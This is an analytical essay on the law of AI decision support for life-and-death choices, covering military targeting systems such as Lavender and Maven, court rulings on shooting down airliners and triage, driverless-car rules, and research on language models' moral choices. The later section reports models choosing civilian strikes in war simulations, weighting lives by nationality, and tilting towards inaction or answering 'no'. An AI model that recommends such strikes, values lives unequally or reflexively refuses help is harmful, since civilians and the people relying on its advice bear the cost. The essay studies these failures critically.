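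Averages can also mislead her. If the house beside the target is equally likely to be empty or to contain a family of eight, the expected number of deaths is four. That is below the threshold, even though the strike has a 50% chance of killing eight people. An officer must find out whether the family is at home if it is feasible to do so, whatever the average.

A threshold for each strike also doesn't limit the total number of civilian deaths. A hundred strikes with four expected deaths each would kill about 400 civilians, and no general would have to consider any of the strikes. This matters more if software can propose 100 targets in a day than it did when analysts took weeks to find them.

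### What +972 reported about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to propose people to attack in Gaza. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) uses the report as an example but warns that its factual basis is disputed. According to +972, Lavender analysed data on Gaza's residents, rated most of them from 1 to 100, and proposed those above a cut-off as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A soldier then checked only that the person was male, because the army knew of no female operatives. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when the man reached home, and an attack followed.

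Israel disputes this account. In Wolf's summary, it replies that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters and that many more civilians had died (cited in Dorsey 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). That report concerned rules that people had set, and looser rules could lead to deaths with or without Lavender.

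If +972 is right, the check was very weak. Suppose the system proposed 1,000 people, of whom 900 were fighters, 30 were women and 70 were men with no link to either armed group. A soldier who checked only that each target was male would remove the 30 women and approve all 70 men. Striking people at home would also endanger their families, and Article 57 would require the army to attack elsewhere if that were feasible. Even if the army could not find them anywhere else, it would still have to show that the deaths of their relatives were not excessive.

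If Israel is right that analysts confirmed each name from independent evidence, Lavender's rating was more like a tip from an informant. The law of war allows an army to start with a poor tip, provided that it checks the tip before attacking.

### Checking a target that software proposes

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian on the target list. Someone first decides which group may lawfully be attacked, such as active members of an armed group. Others then choose how to sort people into members and non-members, and which features to look for, before anyone applies the method to a particular person. Finally, someone has to find that person and confirm his identity. A mistake at any one of these five stages can lead an army to kill the wrong person.

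Wolf gives good reasons for the wider view, though some legal commentary discusses only whether a target is military in law. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. Legal analysis of the intended building would not have helped the people in the embassy. For an AI system, the wider view means that the duty begins with the people who choose the data and the cut-off, well before a proposal reaches an officer's screen.

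The law requires only what is "feasible", which lawyers usually define as practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Commanders can't reason this way about the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which applies however great the military disadvantage.

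Suppose ten of the 100 targets a system proposes are civilians. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each target catches one of the ten, and an analyst who spends 20 minutes catches seven. The longer check takes about 33 hours of work instead of 33 minutes and spares six more civilians, as well as anyone who would have died beside them. If the targets are houses that will still be there tomorrow, and the army has a few analysts to share the work, it should make the longer check. If one target is a launcher about to fire, a shorter check may be all that is feasible for it.

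An army might argue that it had too few analysts to check so many proposals. On Wolf's account this would be a weak excuse, because the duty also applies to the choice of a fast system. An army that can properly check only ten proposals a day may carry out at most ten attacks a day.

The same duty can also be a reason to use AI. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor said that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. If software recognised ambulances more reliably than tired pilots do, a commander who did not use it might be failing to take a feasible precaution.

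The Protocol also gives no number for how sure an officer must be before she attacks. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common idea of a single threshold of certainty, arguing that it neither reflects practice nor properly captures the balance the law requires. Their argument poses a problem for a system that proposes everyone with a rating above, say, 80 as a target. A rating of 80 might be enough to keep watching someone but far too low to justify bombing the flat where he may be sleeping. The officer would also need to know how often people with that rating turn out to be fighters, which she cannot learn from the rating alone.

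### Maven in Syria, Somalia and Iran

The best-documented American system is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to pick out people and vehicles in images and video. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the occupants were three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

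On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But being near a raid does not make a vehicle a military objective, and detecting it was at most the start of verification. The commander had special forces on the ground about 300 metres away and may have had only seconds to decide, so a court might have accepted a mistake. It would still have asked what reason he had, beyond the detection, to think the people inside were fighters.

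Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article. If the average number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike for the other 19.

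The figures count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, since nothing in them suggests that it did. But neither part of them proves that Maven did harm. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. AI might also have made more strikes possible, in which case total deaths could have risen even if each strike was more accurate.

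The scale is now much larger. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that links to Reuters, Brian Hudson writes that the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from sorting satellite images to proposing the target, so the figure doesn't show how many targets Maven chose.

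The same caution applies to a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That is a reason to investigate what AI contributed, but not evidence that software selected the school. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

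### Does counting displace judgment?

Dorsey sees these systems as the latest stage of a habit that began in the Vietnam War, when American officials measured progress in the countryside with a computerised scoring system that used subjective and manipulated data. Officials came to treat the things they could count as the things that mattered. She objects that AI in targeting turns "excessive", a legal and moral judgment about a particular attack, into a quantity to optimise.

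She describes several ways this could happen. Besides automation bias, commanders may adjust too little from the first number they see. If the software predicts four deaths and a scout then reports a wedding next door, a commander might raise the estimate to ten when it should be 60. Officers who rely on the software for years may lose the skill to notice when it is wrong. And once an army has a number for tolerable deaths, its officers may treat deaths below that number as normal and stop looking for ways to avoid them. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) similarly argues that terms such as "collateral damage" help to normalise violence.

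Dorsey also maintains that software will always lack the flexibility for this kind of judgment. That is a risky prediction about engineering, and her legal argument doesn't need it. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so even if a system weighed everything well, a commander who could not explain why the harm was acceptable would have trouble showing that they had met those duties. One could also read the article as requiring a certain analysis, whoever or whatever performs it. The text does not rule this out, but somebody would still have to answer for the result.

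Defenders of estimates can reply that without them, officers often have to guess. A colonel who knows that a bakery usually has 12 people in it at noon and two at night has a reason to wait. Lacking those figures would not make her judgment more humane. Dorsey herself accepts that AI tools can sometimes help to protect civilians. The dangers she lists are real, but most of them come from treating the estimate as if it settled whether to strike. An officer can use a forecast of civilian deaths without letting the same software decide whether the target is worth them.

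Written estimates also make decisions easier to review. Suppose an air force predicts one civilian death in each of 100 strikes, and investigators later find that the strikes killed 300 civilians. Its commanders can no longer say they expect one death per strike, and if they keep using the old method, a court could hold the error against them. A commander who recorded only that the harm was "not excessive" would be much harder to fault. Dorsey recommends comparing predicted and actual harm in this way. The comparison works only if somebody counts the dead honestly, and in Barisha the military rejected the survivor's claim.

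## What an AI system may be built to recommend

No court appears to have ruled on an AI recommendation to sacrifice some people for others. The lawsuits discussed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) concern other harms. A Canadian tribunal refused to let an airline blame its chatbot for what the chatbot had told a customer, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its models. Anyone designing a system for the defence minister therefore has to work from rulings about human decisions, and the entries in the last column of this table are inferences from those rulings, not established law.

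| Ruling | What the court held | Inferred requirement |
|---|---|---|
| German airliner judgment, 2006 | No statute may let the state shoot down a plane with innocent people on board | Find out who is on board, and never recommend the missile if there are passengers |
| Israeli interrogation judgment, 1999 | A criminal defence does not authorise officials to use force under a general rule | Get a statute before installing a rule that recommends force |
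| German triage order, 2021 | Doctors may compare short-term survival but not life expectancy | Leave out life expectancy, and test whether other inputs lower disabled patients' scores |
| *McCann*, 1995 | The authorities wrongly passed on hypotheses as certainties | Keep every doubt visible on the final screen |
| *Finogenov*, 2011 | Russia prepared the medical rescue badly | Estimate deaths from the ambulances and doctors actually available |
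| Beslan judgment, 2017 | Russia wrongly used tank shells and similar weapons where hostages might be | Remove weapons that cannot spare hostages |
| Israeli targeted-killing judgment, 2006 | The army must prefer arrest if the risk to soldiers is acceptable | Look for less harmful means before lethal ones |

The inference from *McCann* is probably the strongest, because that case was about what officials told the people who had to act. The inference from the 2006 airliner judgment is weaker, because the ministry could again reply that advice gives nobody permission to shoot. A court might still object that the ministry had paid for a system built to recommend an unconstitutional killing.

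### Three designs

Suppose the minister has a third option besides shooting and waiting. Fighters can intercept the airliner and warn whoever is flying it to turn away, which would end one attack in ten. At a 20% probability of attack, the expected deaths are 150 for shooting, 207 for warning and 230 for waiting.

A death-minimising system recommends shooting. A filtered system removes the options the law forbids, then picks the one with the fewest expected deaths from the rest. A reporting system gives the minister the facts and how uncertain they are, but does not rank the options.

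The death-minimising system scores every outcome with one number, which makes it simple to build and check. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that systems whose job is to trade lives, including decision support in high-stakes bureaucracies, should not work this way. The argument starts from proofs in population ethics that no formula for scoring outcomes can satisfy several plausible moral principles at once. The proofs are a good reason to distrust any single formula, but they do not provide a method for a minister who must decide within four minutes whether to fire a missile.

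The filtered system can be written as a constrained minimisation. Let A be the set of options, e the evidence, D(a) the number of deaths if the minister takes option a, and L(e) the set of options that the law allows on that evidence. The system solves this problem:

minimise E[D(a) | e] over all a in A, subject to a being in L(e)

E[D(a) | e] is the expected number of deaths from option a, given the evidence e. If L(e) contains every option, this is the death-minimising system. Moving the system to another country changes L(e) but not the calculation.

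| Law in force | When L(e) includes the missile | Output at 20% | Output at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Always | Shoot | Shoot |
| Germany in peacetime | Only attackers are on board | Warn | Warn |
| A state with Model Penal Code § 3.02 | An attack is at least 90% likely and nothing milder would work | Warn | Shoot |
| War, aircraft heading for the offices | Officers have verified the target and the civilian harm is not excessive | Warn | Disputed |
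| War, aircraft heading for an air-defence headquarters | The same | Warn | Probably shoot |

The 90% in the American row is invented, since Section 3.02 gives no figure. A cautious lawyer might remove the missile option altogether, because American courts almost always refuse this defence for intentional homicide. In the wartime rows, enemy soldiers have seized the aircraft. The output for the offices is disputed because saving civilians may not count as a military advantage.

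Some of these conditions are much easier to program than others. The presence of passengers on board is a question of fact, even if the answer may be uncertain, but deciding whether 150 deaths are "excessive" requires judgment. If a filter applies that condition automatically, the commander no longer makes the hardest part of the decision. It would be safer for the system to mark the missile as "lawful only if a commander finds the harm proportionate" and leave it unranked until she does.

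The law also changes, so a German filter written in 2005 would have recommended unlawful killings from the day of the 2006 judgment until somebody updated it. Blycha and colleagues propose checking each act of an AI agent against the law in force at that moment, applying fixed rules to some clauses and interpreting the meaning of others. This would keep the law current, but someone must correctly translate each judgment into a form the system can use, and judges often leave questions open.

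### The lives a filter costs

At a 99% probability of attack, the German filter changes the recommendation from an option with 150 expected deaths to one with about 1,025. A critic could say that the designers knowingly built a machine that lets about 875 more people die.

Part of the reply is that the estimates may be wrong. If the system estimates 20% but the true figure is 5%, waiting leads to about 58 expected deaths and shooting still leads to 150, so the filter saves lives. But when the facts are clear, as with Brooke's aircraft with nobody at the controls, more people die because of the filter.

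The better reply is that the law requires accepting these deaths, and designers have no authority to change that. If officials could set aside a constitutional limit whenever software predicted fewer deaths, the limit would bind only officials without such software. People who think the German rule is wrong can argue for changing it, although in Germany not even a constitutional amendment could change it. That is a lot to ask of the office workers' families, but the alternative is to let a contractor decide a question that the court ruled parliament could not decide.

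Designers must also decide whether to display the options that the filter removes. A line in grey reading "Shoot: 150 expected deaths (unlawful)" would give the minister almost the same information as the death-minimising system. If the line were hidden, she would still know that she could fire a missile. A reasonable compromise is to keep the removed options off her screen but record them, so that a later inquiry could tell parliament how many lives they might have saved.

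### Reporting without ranking

A reporting system avoids the objection that a programmed rule gives permission in advance. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an interface for submarine crews that works partly in this way. When the software cannot classify a vessel as military or civilian, it alerts the operator that the classification needs human input. In the paper's example, a heat map shows that a harpoon on a fishing boat raised the score for "military", so the operator can discount the harpoon.

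The same white paper proposes that a human remain the sole decision-maker, but its system for guarding a military camp would also recommend countermeasures. This shows how easily a reporting system can become an advisory one. The company sells such equipment, and the white paper describes scenarios rather than tests with crews under pressure.

Leaving out the ranking has drawbacks too. If a screen shows 150 people on board, 1,000 in the building and a 20% chance of attack, the minister may do the sum herself and get it wrong. The choice of facts can also influence her decision. If the screen shows the passengers' names but gives the office workers only as a number, she may be slower to give the order to shoot.

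The system could still rank some options without trading lives. For both the passengers and the office workers, warning the aircraft is better than waiting, as long as the interception adds no danger. Shooting helps the office workers but harms the passengers, so the system would leave it unranked. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* explores this kind of partial ordering. This design seems the best one for the airliner case, because it gives the minister useful advice in four minutes without telling her whom to kill.

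In a hospital, filtering the system's inputs works better than having it refuse to rank patients. When two patients need the same ventilator, the law mainly limits which facts may count, so a filter can remove the forbidden facts and the system can still recommend who should get it. If the system refused to rank them, the choice would be left to doctors' unaided judgment, which worried the German judges in 2021.

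### The rules for driverless cars

Germany has written explicit rules on trading lives for one kind of machine, the driverless car. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by an expert commission that the transport minister appointed, sets out twenty rules. Cars must accept damage to property if that prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, they may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, according to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre.

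The commission also forbade offsetting victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several, but it allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. These rules look contradictory, because sacrificing one person to save two also reduces the number of injuries.

Suppose every resident of a city of one million has a 20-in-a-million chance of dying in a road accident each year, and better braking software cuts this to 12 in a million. About eight fewer people die each year, and everyone is safer. Suppose the software also swerves onto the pavement whenever hitting one pedestrian there would avoid hitting two people in the road. This saves lives too, but it kills someone who was in no danger. The commission would allow the braking software but forbid the swerve.

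The commission reasoned that programming is acceptable if it lowers the risk equally for everyone, since it was then in each person's interest before anyone knew who the victims would be. A defender of swerving could use the same argument, because the swerving rule also makes each resident safer if all residents spend equal time on the pavement and in the road. The commission refused to accept swerving on this basis, though its members did not agree on every point. The cases differ under another of its rules, which forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved.

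The commission also distinguished permission from excuse. It thought a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but may not be to blame. A court decides whether the driver is to blame afterwards, from the particular circumstances, and the commission saw no way to turn that judgment into a general instruction for a machine.

In 2021 Germany's parliament put part of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). A driverless car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid all harm, it must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not give either life more weight because of personal characteristics.

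Section 1e does not mention how many people are at risk. Software that steers towards one adult instead of two would not obviously break it, because a head count is not a personal characteristic. It would, however, break the commission's ban on offsetting. A court would probably read the section in light of human dignity and forbid at least the swerve onto the pavement. If the car is going to hit someone whatever it does, the answer is less clear. The government's bill, in the Bundestag's records, kept a separate approval route for vehicles that the armed forces and police use for official tasks.

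### Emergency calls and triage

The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems but does not specify whom those systems should save. It classes as high-risk any AI system that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. Software that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as transcribing a call, can be exempt from this classification.

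In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for these systems from 2 August that year to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date may apply to some triage software sold as a medical device. Developers will then have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, tell users how accurate their systems are and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a system.

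None of this determines whether a dispatcher with one ambulance should send it to a child with burns or a pensioner with chest pain. National law has to supply the criterion, as the German triage ruling partly does. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption probably covers the minister's system, so an ambulance service would face more detailed duties than a ministry deciding whether to shoot down an airliner.

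American researchers have tried to get the criterion from people. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched the In the Moment programme. It studies decisions on which experts disagree, using triage in small military units and mass-casualty events as test cases. The researchers therefore measure how human decision-makers differ, for example in their attitude to risk, and tune an algorithm to match a particular person or group. The plan was to show triage professionals a set of decisions, without revealing which came from an algorithm, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

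This is a sensible way to measure trust, but a trusted medic can still break the law. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded receive treatment. If a respected medic always treats his own side first, an algorithm that matches him perfectly will unlawfully leave wounded enemies waiting. Here too, the algorithm would have to follow the law first and match the medic only where the law leaves a choice.

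### What language models do when asked

An official could also put the question to a general-purpose language model, in which case nobody would have written a rule for trading lives. Researchers have tested what such models recommend or choose in several experiments. Most of the models tested are now old, so the results are better evidence of how models can go wrong than of how often the newest ones do.

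*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, six copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, including strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

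| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each strike on a dual-use or civilian target a casualty score based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. He acknowledges that the scores are rough, and the models could choose a refugee camp as a target, an option a real planning tool should not include. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama chose civilian targets less than 2% of the time. But a system that suggests bombing a hospital once in 100 recommendations is still dangerous if officers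 trust its other recommendations.

A filter could have removed every civilian strike in this experiment, because the targets came with labels. The dual-use strikes were far more common and would have been harder to filter, because whether each was lawful would have depended on what the bridge was for and who was on it.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, looked for the values behind such choices. It made 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a score to each outcome that best explained the choices. To compare lives, it fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their citizens depends only on the difference in b. For example, if a is 1 and b is 2.3 higher for the first country, one life there counts as much as ten in the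 second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives.

If the minister's system used that rate, its advice would depend on people's nationalities. With 150 Japanese passengers and 1,000 American office workers, the threshold for shooting down the plane would rise from 13% to 60%. With the nationalities reversed, it would fall to about 1.5%. Weighting lives by nationality would contradict the principle that all human lives have equal value, on which the German judgments rest.

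However, the rate may not be a stable property of the model. Rewording the question made GPT-4o's differences between nationalities much smaller. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with five models and 50 outcomes, and asked for each choice as part of a task such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but for the median pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when the choice was part of a school essay, but it did so for none of them when asked the question on its own.

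Trhlik and colleagues did not test military, legal or medical tasks, so their results do not show what a model would do in the minister's office. Their findings do suggest that testing it with bare questions is not enough. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) raises a separate doubt. The fitted rankings of seven newer models predicted about 94% of held-back choices, but the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives when the models had something else to do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and others, but it ranks people, companies and countries on matters such as trust and influence, not on whose lives to save.

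Models also tend to favour doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When helping others required action, the models chose to help about half the time, much like people. When helping required only leaving things as they were, people still chose to help about half the time, but the models did so 99.25% of the time, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that a version of Llama without chatbot training showed neither bias, which suggests that the training caused them.

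Two questions can distinguish a model that respects the law from one that simply prefers inaction. The two can look alike because the law often treats killing as worse than letting die. The first question is whether the minister should order the missile, and the second is whether she should call off a missile that will otherwise launch automatically. Under the German rule, the answers are no and yes. A model that simply prefers inaction answers no to both, and following its second answer would kill the passengers.

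*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 such pairs, though not this one. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Within each family the larger model had the lower share, with Llama falling from 49% to 11%. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected scenarios on which different moral theories disagreed. Asking the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias towards inaction, but could push them towards action instead. Even without that instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action both times in 23% of pairs.

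Models also differ in how often they recommend killing as a side effect and killing as a means. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two classic problems to GPT-4o and o1-mini 1,000 times each. In one, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the other, stopping the trolley requires pushing a man off a footbridge. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never advised pushing the man. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time. A ministry that replaced one model with the other could therefore change its policy on killing without anyone deciding to.

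Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Before using a language model, a ministry should at least put the same facts to it in several wordings and reject it if the advice changes. Passing would show only that the advice was consistent, since a model that always recommended shooting at 20% would also pass.

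### Death by calculation

A consistent and lawful system would still face an objection from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. He argued that a machine that decides to kill someone violates that person's dignity, even if it makes no more mistakes than a soldier. In his view, the machine processes the person as data, cannot recognise them as a unique human being or decide to show mercy, and leaves them with nobody to appeal to.

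This is close to the German object formula, and it has come up in the debate about self-driving cars. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020) discusses the concern that letting algorithms decide about life and death could look like endorsing the unequal value of human lives. A ban on weighting by personal characteristics addresses much of that concern, but not the objection from Heyns, who would object to the machine's decision even if it counted everyone equally.

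One reply is that human killing is often just as impersonal. An artillery crew firing at a map reference twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. Heyns could say that the crew might still refuse, while a machine has no conscience to make it stop. That is true, but it matters little to the victims if crews almost never refuse. And if a machine would kill two bystanders where soldiers would kill ten, the bystanders' dignity would be an odd reason to use soldiers, since eight more of them would die.

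Calculation alone can't be the problem either. The German court accepted that doctors may compare patients' odds of survival, and software could calculate those odds without demeaning anyone. Under the 2006 judgment, killing the passengers would be wrong whether the minister or software worked out the 13% threshold.

Heyns's argument therefore matters most where the law would let a human kill, as with an aircraft carrying only attackers. It also applies more clearly to autonomous weapons than to decision support, where a person can consider the people on board if she has time. The German judges relied partly on the attackers' ability to save themselves by turning away, but turning away saves them only if someone is watching for it and can still stop the missile.

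## Following, refusing and overriding a recommendation

If the system only advises, the minister remains free to reject its advice. A person overrides the system by not doing what it recommends, whether that means acting or holding back. There are four cases, because the system can recommend firing the missile or waiting, and the minister can accept or reject either recommendation. No court seems to have decided any of these cases for an AI adviser, so who would be liable must be inferred from the rules on orders, mistakes and the duty to protect.

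### When the system recommends the missile

If a German minister follows the death-minimising system's recommendation to shoot down the airliner at a 20% probability of attack, she is personally responsible for the deaths. The recommendation does not authorise the shootdown, since even parliament could not have authorised it. Her only remaining defence is extra-statutory necessity, which Franz Josef Jung said in 2007 he would rely on. That defence is weak at 20%, because the passengers would probably have landed safely.

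The people who built the system would probably be hard to convict as accessories, because German law requires an accessory to intend to help with the offence, and an engineer who finished the work years earlier probably had no such killing in mind. The state is easier to hold responsible. In the Gibraltar case the Strasbourg judges blamed the authorities for turning a suspicion into a certainty, and a ministry that installs a misleading system does much the same. The ministry would also struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues argue that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using it. They rely mainly on negligence law, but a ministry that knows its software makes odd mistakes seems no better placed than a company.

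If the minister refuses to fire and the aircraft hits the offices, she has obeyed the law, however many people die. But she must still use the lawful means she has, such as sending fighters to warn the aircraft and evacuating the building. If she does neither, her conduct will be much harder to defend to the families of those killed.

Refusal is also legally riskier if no innocent people are aboard. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights set the usual test for the duty to protect. A state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life from a criminal, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have avoided it. If a drone full of explosives is flying towards a stadium and the armed forces could safely stop it, a German official who refuses to act could put the state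 in breach, because section 15a now gives the armed forces the power to stop it.

The German judges said in 2006 that shooting down a piloted aircraft carrying only attackers would not violate dignity, but they struck down the whole of section 14(3), and section 15a covers only unmanned aircraft. The minister therefore has no statute that lets her order the aircraft shot down, and the *Osman* test requires only measures within her powers. The office workers' families would have a better complaint against parliament, which could have filled the gap, although courts give parliaments wide discretion here. In a country with a statute that allows this, the minister's refusal could put the state in breach.

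She should still be wary of the advice. With four people on board, shooting kills at most four, so the system's threshold falls from 13% to 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. Just above that threshold, the system would recommend shooting even though the four people would be innocent in more than 99 cases out of 100. The German court allowed force against attackers because they can end the danger by turning away. That reason does not apply to four people whose radio has probably failed. Refusing could count against her only if the probability were far higher and the people on board had ignored a clear warning.

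A colonel who rejects a proposed strike does not break the law of war's rules on attacks, because those rules limit attacks and do not require them. She may still have to explain her refusal to a general who ordered the strike.

### When the system recommends waiting

Suppose the system estimates a 5% probability and recommends waiting. The minister waits, and 1,150 people die. If the system had a good record and she had no other information, it would be hard to show that she ought to have known of the attack. It would be much easier if the system could not take telephone calls into account and a flight attendant had called to say that the hijackers had killed the pilots, because the authorities would then have known something that the estimate left out.

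Cases like this are more likely to arise in an ambulance control room than in a defence ministry. For example, a caller might say that her father's lips are blue, and the dispatcher might accept the software's grading of the call as non-urgent. A court would probably ask what a competent dispatcher would have done after hearing that. Such errors are also harder to discover than the wrongful shooting down of an aircraft, which leaves wreckage, because a death after a late ambulance may look like the natural result of the illness.

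In the fourth case the system recommends waiting at 10%, and the minister overrides it and fires. She then needs her own legal basis, and the system's log proves that she was warned. If a fighter pilot has just seen an armed man at the controls, the minister has good reasons for her belief. A general feeling that the software is too cautious would not be enough. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar error when they fired on an airliner that their own equipment had tracked correctly.

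In war, the log could be used as evidence to convict her. Under Article 8 of the Rome Statute, a commander commits a war crime by launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. If her screen showed 60 expected deaths, she would have difficulty denying that she knew, whereas a prediction that was too low would make her knowledge easier to deny.

Officials have a reason to accept advice they doubt, because they can blame the system if they follow bad advice but have nobody else to blame if they override good advice. A ministry could reduce this imbalance by asking officials for a short written reason whether they follow or override a recommendation.

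### Orders and the duty to refuse them

The minister does not fire the missile herself. She gives an order to a pilot, and soldiers normally have to obey orders. Section 11 of the German Soldiers Act sets two limits on this duty:

- A soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and the refusal does not count as disobedience.
- A soldier must refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. If he obeys anyway, he is guilty only if he recognised the crime or it was obvious from what he knew.

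Since the 2006 judgment, an order to shoot down an airliner full of passengers clearly falls under the first limit, so the pilot may refuse it without penalty. It is less certain whether he must refuse, because the judges left open whether the shooting would be a crime, which means he may be prosecuted if he obeys.

The pilot might also refuse the order because he wrongly thinks there are passengers on board. Section 11 then protects him only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to challenge the order through legal channels first. A pilot in flight has no time for a legal challenge, so the dispute would be about whether he could have avoided the mistake. More officers could face such questions now that the 2026 amendment lets the defence ministry delegate some decisions.

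Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Decades earlier, an Israeli military court had considered what makes an order manifestly unlawful. In October 1956 Israeli border police with orders to shoot anyone who was out after curfew killed nearly 50 Arab villagers from Kafr Qasim, most of them coming home from work and unaware of the curfew. The court convicted several of the police, and Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying over it like a black flag.

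A colonel who attacks on software's recommendation cannot use the Article 33 defence of superior orders, because software is not a superior and nobody has a legal duty to obey it. The position changes if a general orders her to approve every target that the system rates above 80. She is then obeying a person, and the general is responsible for the order. She would still lose the defence if she learned that many people rated above 80 were civilians and knew that approving them all was unlawful.

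American policy also keeps responsibility with commanders. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. This makes it clear who is accountable within the armed forces, but commanders who are eager to use a system may be slow to find fault with it.

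### Relying on a machine's mistake

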